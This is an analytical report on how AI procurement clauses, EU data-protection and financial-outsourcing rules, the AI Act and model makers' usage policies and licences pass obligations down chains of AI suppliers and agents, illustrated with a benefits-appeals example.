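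Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government side-by-side access to the old and new versions for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. The government may also run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. These tests are better evidence than signed statements, but mainly of how the system behaves. Running a hundred old appeals through the system could show that it often leaves out dates, but not whether a supplier had kept the appeals.

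For agents, the clause requires something close to a record of the delegation chain. According to Zava, the contractor must provide a summary of intermediate actions, the choice of models, the sources consulted and any access by human reviewers. In the benefits example, the reviewer could learn from such a summary that a translation agent had handled the doctor's letter. The duty covers only what the system does and records. If a capability the clause requires does not exist when the contract begins, the contractor may develop it on a best-efforts basis and offer an interim substitute. The clause goes further than the audit rights in the standard commercial clause, which do not oblige a company to create records, but a poorly designed system could still leave gaps.

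At the end of the contract, the contractor must permanently delete government data and document the deletion in writing. This duty covers copies and derivatives, including fine-tuned model weights and embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. If the government terminates the contract for cause, the contractor may also have to pay decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order's value.

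The clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including click-through terms. Otherwise, a contractor could promise in the signed contract to limit its use of the data and then remove that limit through online terms that an official accepted with a click.

### The clause's legal standing

GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, the same kind of memo that the Pentagon used to suspend its cybersecurity assessments. Contracting officers could use the clause at once and had to include it in new solicitations from 19 October. They can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. The general rules in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) require an officer who adds new terms to an existing contract to do so "with appropriate consideration", which usually means offering the contractor something of value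 in return. The deviation stays in effect until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation.

GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule in an update set for 6 November. It had already left the clause out of two earlier updates, and it is unclear whether this one went ahead with the clause in it. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, apparently had not begun by late November. GSA had announced no dates for it at the start of October, and Zava still described it as a future step on 27 November. Contractors therefore have to comply with a text that GSA may still rewrite, and some may put off renegotiating their suppliers' terms until it is settled.

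### Why open-weight models get no exception

The final clause keeps some requirements on the origin and foreign control of AI components, but contractors need not pass these requirements down for fully open models or open-source software components. The developer of a fully open model publishes its architecture and parameters, the code used to build and run it, and the data used to train and test it. The exception does not cover open-weight models, because their developers publish the parameters but not the training code and data.

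GSA's reasoning probably concerns what outsiders can check. Anyone can examine a fully open model's training data for material planted to produce hidden behaviour, and a well-funded laboratory could in principle retrain the model and compare the results. If only the parameters are available, a user can test how the model behaves but can't see what produced that behaviour. The maker's identity then matters more because the user has to trust the maker.

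This argument is reasonable, but few buyers will ever read through a large model's training data, so the benefit depends on whether independent researchers do. The exception may also be of little use if few fully open models perform well enough for the work. Nvidia had submitted a letter, signed by more than 230 companies, defending open-weight models in particular. GSA exempted publishers of open-weight models from the duties on government data, but companies that use those models must still meet the foreign-control requirements.

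In the benefits example, the consultancy would have to pass the foreign-control terms down to the translation company, because that company runs an open-weight model. If the company switched to a fully open model, the consultancy could leave those terms out.

### The clause applied to the benefits appeals

If the benefits agency is a US federal agency and hires the consultancy through a GSA contract, the clause may not apply. It covers purchases of chatbots, agents, AI-enabled document tools and similar systems, but it does not apply when LLM use is limited to the contractor's internal systems. The agency is buying summaries. Its officials never log in to the document platform and might not know that the consultancy uses one.

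The agency could reply that a platform run by another company, which passes the appeals to several more, is not really an internal system. But the consultancy could point out that the government neither receives nor uses the tool. GSA made the exception because, without it, a contractor whose staff used AI to edit their emails might have had to renegotiate its software contracts. But the man whose medical letter is in the file faces the same risk whether an official or a consultant uploads it.

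In Deloitte's case, a clause like GSA's would probably have covered the code analysis, which ran on the Australian department's own account, but the exception might well have excluded the firm's own citation tools. A contracting officer can override the exception by specifying that the clause applies to a contractor's internal tools, but the officer has to know about the tools or think to ask.

If the agency's contracting officer does this, the clause applies to the parties as follows.

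| Party | Handles the appeals? | AI work | Does the clause have to reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Yes | Uses the platform | Bound directly, as prime contractor |
| Document platform | Yes | Runs the orchestrating agent | Yes |
| Cloud host | Yes | Runs the commercial model | Yes |
| Translation company | Yes | Runs the translation agent | Yes |
| Developer of the commercial model | Depends on how the host runs the model | Designed the model | Only if it handles the text |
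| Server rental company | Yes | Arguably none | Unclear |
| Maker of the open-weight model | No | Designed the model | No |

The server rental company counts as a subcontractor because the letters pass through its machines, but renting out machines may not amount to deploying or operating an LLM. If it does not, the translation company has no duty to put the clause in the rental contract. The final text allows hosting companies access to government data "only to the extent necessary" for the contract, but without the clause, the rental company would not have agreed to that limit. The Pentagon's cybersecurity clause is closer to Nvidia's principle because it binds any subcontractor that receives the protected information, whatever work it does.

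Reports of a breach would also be slow to arrive. If each company copies the 72-hour duty so that it reports to its own customer, and each uses the full time, the platform will learn of a breach three days after the translation company discovers it, the consultancy after six and the agency after nine.

If the developer of the commercial model receives the text, it may also count as a subcontractor, although it has agreed to nothing. It sells the same service to thousands of customers, so it could argue that it does not supply anything "in connection with" this particular contract. If that argument fails, the consultancy has to show that the clause was passed down to a company that may never have heard of it.

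The precedence rule settles conflicts between the clause and other terms only for companies that have accepted the clause, so it does not solve this problem. The contract between the cloud host and the developer stays the same until those two companies change it. The consultancy could therefore owe the agency protections that the developer has never promised to anyone. The consultancy might be able to show through its documented "best efforts" that it vetted the developer properly, but the developer's contract would still lack the clause.

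If the cloud host runs the model on its own machines and the developer never receives the text, the developer falls outside the clause. This makes sense for duties on data use, but less for duties on behaviour, because the developer still decides how the model responds. If a new version starts omitting medical dates from its summaries, the consultancy must report the change within seven days of identifying it, but the clause doesn't require the developer to tell anyone. Duties on behaviour would have to apply to whoever controls the model, and the clause's final text has no separate flow-down for companies that have only that control.

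GSA made some allowance for this in model retirements. If an outside company controls the retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor when it becomes available. Model makers' usual practice may give buyers enough time anyway. Zava cites a notice that Anthropic sent developers on 30 September, 61 days before it was due to retire one of its Claude models. That is about twice the 30 days the clause sets for testing a major new version.

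The maker of the open-weight model supplies no service under the contract, so GSA was right not to give it duties on data it will never see. But the translation company still has to meet the foreign-control requirements, and it may have to rely on whatever the maker has published about itself. If that information is incomplete or false, the company probably has no contractual right to anything better. It does have an advantage over customers of the commercial model, because the downloaded parameters stay the same until it replaces them, so the maker cannot change the model's behaviour on its own.

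## Approving and inspecting each further supplier: data protection and financial outsourcing rules

GSA's clause lets the contractor choose its suppliers, provided it chooses carefully. Two European laws also give the party at the top of the chain some control over that choice. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company that handles personal data for another organisation needs that organisation's permission before it brings in another company. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to control how their technology suppliers subcontract, and its detailed rules entitle those firms to inspect the subcontractors.

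### Who counts as a supplier

Suppose the benefits agency is in an EU country. Under the GDPR, the agency is the controller of the appeals, because it decides what to use them for and how. The consultancy is a processor, a company that handles personal data on a controller's behalf. The platform and the companies below it are sub-processors, which handle personal data for another processor.

Under the GDPR, it is hard to argue that the document platform is only a tool, because it stores the man's medical letter and storage counts as processing. For the same reason, the server rental company is a sub-processor, although GSA's clause might not have covered it. The maker of the open-weight model never receives the letter, so it has no role in the processing.

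*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidelines from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), applies much the same test to the services an agent calls. A service is a processor if it receives personal information as part of the task, but it has no role under data protection law if it receives none and can't link the request to a user. The owner of an online dictionary therefore needs no approval if the translation agent only looks up a Vietnamese medical term, but does need it if the agent sends the dictionary the whole letter.

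### Permission for each new link

Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the agency can authorise sub-processors in two ways. With specific authorisation, it approves each sub-processor in writing, for a particular activity and period. With general authorisation, it accepts a list at the start, and the consultancy may change the list after giving the agency time to object.

If the agency doesn't reply to a request for specific authorisation, the request counts as refused, according to *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. Under general authorisation, by contrast, a change goes ahead unless the agency objects. A platform with thousands of customers will usually insist on general authorisation, since otherwise one customer that doesn't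 reply could hold up a change for everyone.

Under general authorisation, the processor must still notify the controller of each change of sub-processor, and updating a web page without telling the controller is not enough. The EDPB also wants the controller to set criteria for choosing sub-processors, such as their expertise and security measures. It reasons that choosing who receives the data is one of the decisions that make an organisation the controller.

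Each contract down the chain must then impose the "same data protection obligations" as the one above. The EDPB reads this as requiring the same substance, so the wording can differ. This avoids some of the problems with copied clauses. For example, the platform can rewrite a duty to report breaches to name the right recipient, as long as it keeps the duty.

The consultancy is fully liable to the agency if a sub-processor fails to meet its obligations, even if the consultancy put the right terms in its contract with the platform. The agency also remains responsible, and may have to answer for unlawful processing done in its name even if it checked every supplier properly.

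### How far down the agency has to look

In July 2024 the Danish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a controller must identify every company in the chain or only the first line of sub-processors. The EDPB answered that the controller must identify every company, whatever the risk. The controller should have each company's name, address, contact person and a description of what it does ready at all times, and the processor should supply this information without being asked.

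One reason is the man's right to ask who has received his data. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that people who ask are entitled to the actual names of the recipients. There are exceptions, including when the recipients cannot be identified. In the EDPB's view, however, a controller should in principle always be able to retrieve the names, so the agency could have difficulty relying on that exception if an agent had chosen the translation company and nobody had recorded the choice. The man's request can therefore force the agency to trace the chain.

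The names also help when something goes wrong. If the doctor corrects a diagnosis, the agency generally has to pass the correction to everyone who received the letter. If the translation company goes bankrupt, the agency can contact the server rental company directly, though the two have no contract with each other.

The controller must check that every processor in the chain offers "sufficient guarantees" of protection, and must be able to prove that it did. Higher risks require deeper checks, so medical letters call for more checking than a list of office addresses. The agency may rely on information from the consultancy unless that information is incomplete or raises questions. It can also send questionnaires, ask for certificates and audit reports, or visit.

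The EDPB does not require controllers to collect every contract between processors and sub-processors. The agency handling the benefits appeals should decide case by case, and check a sample. Under the European Commission's standard clauses, it can ask for copies, from which the processor may remove trade secrets. The board's advice is in some tension with itself, since it concedes that a controller may be unable to judge a sub-processor's guarantees without reading the contract, and adds that a contract cannot by itself prove that anyone follows it. The agency could sensibly start by reading the translation company's contract, but it would learn no more about the company's actual practice than it would from an attestation.

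Even keeping a list of names may be unrealistic for some controllers. If a processor used ten sub-processors, each of them used ten more, and so on for three tiers, the controller would have 1,110 companies to track. In practice the number would be lower, because many of those companies would be the same few cloud hosts and only companies that handle this controller's data count. The benefits agency has perhaps five names to record. A small charity that subscribes to a large office suite could have far more and no staff to look into them, and such organisations may file the list without reading it. The opinion guides regulators in applying the GDPR, and a court could take a more lenient view.

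### When a model maker becomes a controller

A processor may use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions. If it decides for itself what the data is for, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use. For example, suppose the cloud host passes the man's letter to the developer of the commercial model, and the developer keeps it to train its next model. The developer would then be using the letter for its own purpose, because the agency did not ask for that training.

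As a controller, the developer would need its own legal basis for keeping the letter and would have to tell the man. Health information is also "special category" data, which the GDPR forbids anyone to process unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. None of these seems to cover a stranger's disability appeal. The agency would face legal trouble too, because it would have let health data pass to another controller for a purpose unrelated to the appeal.

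Training a model doesn't always make the developer a controller. If the agency asked the developer to fine-tune a model on old appeals, for the agency's use alone, the developer would probably remain a processor. A company can also become a controller without training anything. The AEPD lists security, along with retraining, as a purpose that may be unrelated to the original controller's, and accepts that such uses can be lawful. A developer that keeps prompts for a month to look for misuse of its service might therefore be a processor when it writes the summary and a controller for the copy it keeps. Calling the developer a processor in the contract doesn't settle its role, which depends on what it actually does.

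On 4 December 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) disclosed that several global technology companies had intended to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools would read after users connected their accounts. The commission told the companies that this would break the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Several also made commitments about special category data, but discussions on that subject continue.

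The Irish case concerned personal email and messaging accounts, and a contracted service for a public agency might come with stricter terms. But it shows how regulators can help where flow-down clauses are weak. A regulator does not need a contract with the developer, and one conversation between them can change what happens to every customer's data. So far the companies have only made commitments, and the commission has said it will work to ensure that they keep them.

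### Thirty days' notice for a choice made in seconds

The GDPR sets no fixed notice period for a new sub-processor. The EDPB asks that controllers get enough time to object, and many commercial contracts allow thirty days. Translating the man's letter takes a few seconds, so if the platform's agent found the translation company in an online directory that morning, the agency would have learned about the company only after the letter had been sent.

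The problem disappears if the agent chooses from a fixed list. If the agency has accepted three translation companies, the agent can pick the cheapest or quickest for each letter, and the thirty days apply only when the platform wants to add a fourth. If the agent may search for services itself, the platform would have to hold the letter for a month whenever the agent found a new one. Article 28 therefore more or less rules out using an agent to hire suppliers the agency hasn't already accepted at run time, when the work involves personal data.

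The EDPB treats criteria for general authorisation as a supplement to the list and the notice, not a replacement, so the agency probably could not just approve a category, such as any translation service in the EU with a recognised security certificate. There is a reasonable case for changing this. Software can check a certificate in a second, while an official given thirty days may not check it at all. The agent could also record each company's name so that the agency could still answer the man's request. However, the agency would lose the chance to refuse a company that meets every formal criterion but, for example, was recently reported to be selling customers' data.

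The agency and the consultancy also cannot blame the agent for the choice. In what it calls early thoughts on agentic AI, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists the difficulty of settling controller and processor roles along an agent's supply chain among the new risks. But the ICO is clear that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. In its report, quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the regulator writes that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility".

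Thirty days can be too short even for an ordinary change. Suppose the translation company gives the platform thirty days' notice that it will move to a new server rental company. The platform and the consultancy each take a week to pass this on, so the agency hears on day 14. The agency then takes ten days to decide to object. If the consultancy and the platform each take another week to pass the objection back, it reaches the translation company on day 38, eight days after the letters began going to the new servers. The parties could avoid this by having every sub-processor notify the agency directly.

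An objection that arrives in time may still achieve little, because the translation company is unlikely to keep its old servers for one agency three contracts away. The platform can then switch to another translation company or the agency can take its appeals elsewhere, but for a small customer of a large platform, leaving is often the only option.

These notices may not cover changes to the service itself. If the developer replaces its model, there is no new sub-processor to approve, because the company is still the same. The AEPD warns that online suppliers often change their terms unilaterally, and sometimes the service too, without notice. It advises controllers to keep reviewing both and to retain control over when updates go live. It also suggests using an AI agent to watch for changed terms.

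### Lists, retention limits and regional hosting

The AEPD recommends using a catalogue of approved services and their versions as a whitelist, so that the agent may call only those services. Each task can have a narrower list. Language models sometimes invent services that do not exist, and a whitelist also stops the agent from calling them. The loss of flexibility is small for now because, as Tomašev and colleagues describe, most agents already follow hard-coded routes.

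A whitelist restricts only the agent it applies to. The platform can limit its orchestrating agent to one translation company, but that company's agent may send a scanned page to a handwriting-recognition service that is on nobody's list. Every company that runs an agent needs its own whitelist, and the agency has to receive the names on it.

Retention limits reduce the harm when a list fails. The strictest version is zero retention, under which a service keeps no record of the text it receives or returns. If the translation company keeps nothing, it has nothing to train on or lose in a later breach. It is still a sub-processor because it processed the letter, so the agency still needs its name. Zero retention also makes mistakes harder to investigate, because nobody can look up what the translation agent produced. The AEPD's sensible solution is for the shared component to record only each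 request's origin and type, while the controller's own log for that task holds the content, so that the agency has the only copy.

Regional hosting, where a supplier promises to keep data on servers in the EU, is meant to address the GDPR's restrictions on transferring personal data outside the European Economic Area. But people outside the area may still be able to read data stored inside it, and the EDPB notes that such remote access can count as a transfer. An engineer outside the area who opens the man's letter to fix a fault may therefore undo the benefit of hosting it in Frankfurt. A supplier inside the area may also be ordered to disclose data under a foreign country's law, for example through a parent company.

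A simpler remedy is to shorten the chain. The AEPD observes that an agent running entirely on an organisation's own systems raises no further questions about who is responsible. The platform could download the same open-weight model that the translation company uses and run it on its own machines. Two fewer companies would then handle the letter, so the agency would have two fewer suppliers to check. However, the platform would need the skill to run the model well, and its translations might be worse than a specialist's.

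### Financial firms' right to inspect subcontractors

DORA doesn't apply to a benefits agency, so this example uses a private insurer that pays disability claims and subscribes directly to the document platform. The platform is now at tier one, the translation company at tier two and the server rental company at tier three. The insurer would probably treat claims handling as a "critical or important" function, in which case it has to follow *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) on subcontracted technology services.

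The insurer must decide before signing whether the platform may subcontract the service. It may sign only if it has established, among other things, that the platform can identify all the subcontractors supporting the function and has the staff and expertise to monitor them. The insurer also needs enough expertise of its own. This requirement is hard to meet for the many organisations that buy AI services because they lack people who understand them.

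The contract must then require subcontractors to give the insurer and its supervisors the same access, inspection and audit rights as the platform does. This goes further than the GDPR, under which a duty to cooperate with audits passes from one contract to the next and the agency would normally start with the consultancy. Under the financial rules, the insurer's auditors should be able to inspect the translation company directly, even though the insurer has no contract with it. Whether the insurer could enforce that right in court may depend on national rules on privity of contract. The insurer can still put pressure on the platform, which promised to obtain the right, and the supervisors' involvement gives the translation company a further reason to allow the inspection.

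The auditors could examine access controls, retention settings and the contract with the server rental company. With zero retention, they would have little else to inspect unless the insurer or the platform keeps its own log.

The rules on changes are stricter than those in many commercial contracts. The platform must announce any "material change" to its subcontracting in good time, and may go ahead only once the insurer has approved it or let the notice period pass without objecting. The insurer can reserve the right to terminate if the platform goes ahead over its objection, goes ahead without approval before the notice period ends, or subcontracts something the contract did not explicitly permit. An agent could trigger the last of these grounds for termination within seconds by sending claims to a newly discovered service.

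A platform might argue that switching between translation services is not material. The European Commission tells firms to focus on subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service, including all those whose disruption would impair its security or continuity. If the agent can choose among five translation companies, losing one would hardly disrupt the service, so the insurer gains continuity. But five companies now read claimants' medical letters instead of one. The reference to security gives the insurer a good argument that all five matter, but the regulation never defines "material", so the insurer would do better to define it in the contract.

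It is also somewhat unclear how far below the first supplier a financial firm must keep monitoring. The regulation's preamble describes identifying the overall chain as essential. According to Bauer Group's *RTS (EU) 2025/532*, a page on a company's documentation site, the Commission rejected an earlier draft in January 2025 because an article on monitoring the subcontracting chain went beyond what DORA allowed. The final version, in force since July 2025, omits that article and assigns most of the continuous monitoring to the tier-one supplier. The financial firm must still repeat its own risk assessment periodically, and it keeps final responsibility even if it relies on the supplier's assessment.

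### Human oversight under the AI Act

Someone has to read a particular summary to find that it has left out the doctor's dates, because approving suppliers and inspecting their servers will not reveal the omission. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, and Annex III includes systems used by or for public authorities to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits.

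The act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust its output too much, and override or stop it. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, and Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

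Neither duty applies to benefits systems yet. An amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The act takes full effect in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

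Even then, the platform might say that its system is not high-risk. The act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, provided they do not materially influence the decision. A summary looks like preparation, but it seems to materially influence the decision if the official reads half a page instead of four, because whatever it leaves out will play no part. The agency's position would be stronger if its officials routinely opened the original file, though they would save less time.

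The consultancy is the most likely deployer, since its staff operate the system. The agency only receives the result, so Article 26 may not oblige it to supervise anything. If the platform's maker never intended the product for benefits cases, Article 25 may also move the provider's duties to whichever company put it to that use. An agency that wants a named person to check each summary would be wise to require this in its contract now, rather than wait until it is clear who must do it under the act.

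Article 22 of the GDPR already offers a narrower protection, a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions. Here an official decides the appeal, so on paper the decision isn't solely automated. That position would be hard to defend if the official approved every outcome the summaries pointed to without looking further.

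### A reviewer two contracts above the agent

The consultancy's reviewer is one contract above the orchestrating agent and two above the translation agent. This distance causes difficulty with nearly every factor the AEPD lists for judging whether human supervision is effective. The supervisor should have the authority to change the outcome, but the reviewer can reject a summary and cannot stop the translation agent or correct its instructions. The supervisor should have the skills to evaluate the result, but the reviewer probably cannot read Vietnamese. The supervisor should also know how the system obtained its input, but the reviewer may not have been told that a machine translated the letter.

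It is harder for an outsider to judge whether the reviewer is independent and has enough time. If the agency pays the consultancy for each summary, a reviewer who rejects many summaries costs their employer money. A manager who allows three minutes for a four-page appeal and a medical letter in effect makes the reviewer skim.

More time would help a reviewer catch only some of the errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that out of 1,000 appeals, 40 summaries misreport the English text and another 20 report it faithfully but rest on a wrong translation. A reviewer who compares the summaries with the English text and catches four out of five misreported ones will find 32 of the 60 errors. With unlimited time, the reviewer might find all 40 misreported summaries but would still miss the 20 bad translations unless the English happened to read oddly. The consultancy needs someone who can read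 the appeals in their original language to catch those.

It does not need to hire a Vietnamese speaker for every appeal. The platform could mark each machine-translated passage and show the original beside it, so the reviewer knows which passages may be mistranslated. A translator could check a random sample to estimate how often the translation agent fails, but this would not help people whose appeals fall outside the sample. The agency could also send the man the summary in Vietnamese and ask whether anything is missing. He knows his case better than anyone in the chain and has the strongest reason to notice a missing date. But some appellants will be too ill to reply, and translating the summary back by machine may introduce new mistakes, so his silence should not count as approval.

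The agency can also measure how good the review is. The AEPD recommends regular audits of human supervision where it affects the processing. It also recommends testing AI systems against cases with a known correct result, and the same method would work on reviewers. The agency could remove a date or a diagnosis from twenty summaries, mix them in with the others sent for review, and count how many came back corrected. If only three did, the agency would have learned more about the review than it could from any signed statement that a qualified person checks every summary.

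Such a test should lead to changes in the system as well as a conversation with the reviewer. The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility onto users or human supervisors as one of the threats posed by agents. If a consultancy employs a reviewer who cannot see the translation, it can blame the reviewer for errors, but it has not made the man's appeal any safer.

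## Limits on behaviour: usage policies, licences and instructions passed between agents

The benefits agency can use planted errors to test how well the consultancy's staff check the summaries. The AI systems also have to keep within limits, such as the agency's ban on recommending whether an appeal should succeed. The agency passes this ban to the consultancy, which passes it to the platform, which passes it to its suppliers.

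Other limits come from the makers of the models. The developer of the commercial model has a usage policy, a set of rules on what people may do with its models, and applies it to everyone who builds on them. The maker of the open-weight model may have attached conditions to its licence. The consultancy is subject to both the agency's limits and the makers', because it has promised to obey the agency and relies on the makers' models.

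A company can usually satisfy both sets of rules by following the stricter one. If the agency bans recommendations and the developer allows them with human review, the consultancy makes none. The rules conflict when one side requires something the other forbids.

### How model makers bind their customers' customers

Model makers have the same privity problem as the agency, but at the other end of the chain. They have a contract with the company that buys access to a model, but often none with the people who use that company's product. xAI, which develops the Grok models, states in its customer agreement that customers may build its models into their own products, but that this creates no contract between xAI and the products' users, and that the customer remains responsible to xAI.

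Other makers also hold the direct customer responsible. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow "Customer and its Users" to use the service only in line with the company's usage policy. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement made customers responsible for what people did through their applications, and barred customers from letting those people break OpenAI's policies. For many preview models, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* require customers to ensure that they and their end users only test the models, unless Google agrees otherwise.

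These are mostly duties to ensure compliance, so the customer can choose how to tell its own users. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* are more specific for its workplace plans, requiring customers to inform users that the policy applies.

IPsoft's *Generative AI Terms* (2024) show how a platform in the middle of a chain may pass the rules on. IPsoft asks its customers to follow the terms of four model makers (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere) and links to each set. It says it must notify customers that these terms may apply, so a customer can't tell from the list which policy governs a particular request. The links lead to whatever each maker currently publishes. OpenAI has updated its usage policies three times since IPsoft's terms took effect in December 2024, so a customer who read them then may now be breaking a rule it hasn't seen.

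Anthropic promises not to train models on its commercial customers' content, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement included a similar promise unless the customer agreed otherwise. IPsoft, however, reserves the right to train on inputs and outputs after removing identifying details and combining the rest with other customers' data. If the document platform had such a term, an agency that checked only the model developer's promise would wrongly conclude that nobody could train on the appeals. Removing the man's name might not protect him, since a rare illness and a few dates can be enough to identify someone.

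Connecting an outside service can weaken the maker's promise in the same way. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), when ChatGPT sends information to a third-party app, the app's own terms govern what happens to it. If a consultancy employee connected a translation app to ChatGPT, OpenAI's promise not to train would not cover the app's copy of the letter. OpenAI also makes users responsible for giving its agents clear instructions and suitable limits, and for reviewing what the agents do.

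Model makers can cut off access without going to court, which the agency cannot do. Anthropic can suspend a customer if any of that customer's users breaks the usage policy, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. A platform could therefore lose its model, and thousands of its customers could lose the service, because one of them misused it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement included the narrower option of asking the customer to suspend the responsible person's account.

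The maker can use this power only if it notices the misuse. Anthropic monitors how people use its models and can ask customers for information. But a request to summarise a disability appeal looks the same whether the official then reads the whole file or signs whatever the summary suggests. A missing human review is therefore much harder for the maker to detect than a request for malware.

### A clash over one sentence

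Suppose the commercial model is one of Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to customers who reach its models through cloud hosts and to the end users of products built on those models. Anthropic therefore intends the policy to cover the platform and the consultancy, although neither has signed anything with Anthropic.

The policy has extra rules for what Anthropic calls high-risk recommendations. These include determining whether someone is eligible for public benefits and recommending the outcome of an administrative case. Before anyone acts on such a recommendation, a qualified person with the authority to change it must review it properly. Someone must also clearly tell the person affected that AI helped produce it. Internal summaries are exempt unless they are the recommendation itself.

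As long as the agency bans recommendations, the consultancy's half-page summaries fall within this exemption, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require anyone to tell the man about the AI. Suppose the agency has a backlog and changes the contract so that every summary must end with a sentence on whether the appeal should succeed, which is a recommendation. The contract also forbids the consultancy to contact appellants or disclose how it produces the summaries, and the agency's decision letters don't mention AI. The consultancy can't tell the man without breaking its contract, but if nobody tells him, the platform may lose access to the model.

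The agency could solve the problem by adding a line to its letters. If it refuses, the consultancy's staff could read the appeals and write the final sentence themselves, so that the AI produces only an internal summary. This would work only if the staff formed their own view, and it would use up much of the time the agency wanted to save.

GSA's rule that its clause overrides conflicting terms of service would not stop Anthropic from suspending access under terms it had agreed with others. Anthropic sometimes negotiates different restrictions with government customers, but here the agency is not its customer and the consultancy is not a government body.

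The platform could also switch to another model, which would change the rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review. These actions include steps that materially affect a person's access to essential services, including government ones. The policies do not generally require telling the person affected that AI was involved. Where the law allows, Anthropic waives human review for some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as granting a benefit, but OpenAI's policies have no such exception.

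If the orchestrating agent picks whichever model is cheaper at the moment, two appeals on the same morning could fall under different rules. The consultancy would be wise to adopt the stricter rule on each point, so that a person reviews every recommendation and every appellant learns that AI was involved. This requires the agency's cooperation, so the consultancy should discuss the model makers' policies with the agency before signing the contract.

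### Conditions attached to a downloaded model

The translation company runs its model on rented servers, so the model's maker can't suspend its access. A maker who wants to restrict use can instead publish the model under a behavioural-use licence, which prohibits certain uses, such as military ones. These licences commonly require anyone who builds an application on the model to include the original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. This requirement is much like a flow-down clause, but nobody negotiates it.

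Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced how often such terms survive. They collected licence information on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They then searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for Python programs that named any of 9,112 popular models. Excluding programs that mentioned a model only in a comment and did not run it left 136,375 applications using 6,999 models.

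Restrictive terms disappeared at both steps. Where the researchers could compare licences, 17.5% of links from a dataset to a model broke the dataset's licence by the researchers' rules. For links from a model to an application, the figure was 35.5% (128,568 of 362,424). In most of these cases, the model had a machine-learning licence, the category that includes behavioural-use licences, and the application had a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code. Applications kept a machine-learning licence in only 0.4% of cases.

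The 35.5% figure probably overstates how often developers broke the law. Many of the applications may only fetch the model from Hugging Face when someone runs the code, and whether their developers must repeat the model's terms depends on the wording of the licence. Under a compatibility table based on the European Commission's licensing tool, only 3.2% of the same links were violations. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably reply that such tables do not account for the restrictions in machine-learning licences. But most of the violations they found depend on how they interpret this one category.

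The result is more convincing as a measure of how often the next user would see the restrictions. Someone who downloads an application with a permissive licence has little reason to suspect that the model inside it comes with a list of banned uses. The conflicts between model and application licences seem to come mostly from carelessness. The researchers' tool for suggesting compatible licences found at least one for 86.4% of them.

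The study covers public code, much of it probably by students and hobbyists, and a translation company with a lawyer might do better. But the company sells translations without giving anyone a copy of the model, so the model's licence may not require it to tell customers anything. If that licence banned use in decisions on public benefits, the platform could send the man's letter without knowing about the ban. The model's maker probably wouldn't find out, and even if it did, it would have to sue the translation company.

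### What suppliers must tell each other under the AI Act

Setting sensible limits for a model requires knowing how it tends to fail, and the EU's AI Act obliges some suppliers to share this information. The duties depend on which company is the provider of a high-risk system. They will matter for benefits systems once the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

A contractor can become the provider without writing any code. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The consultancy could therefore become the provider if the document platform was never meant for benefits cases. It would then have to meet the provider's obligations, including an assessment of whether the system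 conforms to the act.

The platform would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the consultancy. Since July 2026 the article has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the platform owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. This exemption is fair to a company that never wanted such work, but any platform can put such a statement in its standard terms as a precaution. The consultancy would then have the provider's duties without a right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

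Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the act. Components include models, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes. The amended text names them explicitly. While lawmakers were negotiating the changes, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches.

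The article does not specify how far down the chain these agreements must go. If the consultancy is the provider, it has a contract with the platform but none with the translation company, whose service is arguably also part of the system. The consultancy may have to sign an agreement with the translation company, or it may be enough for the platform to sign one. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which could at least suggest an answer.

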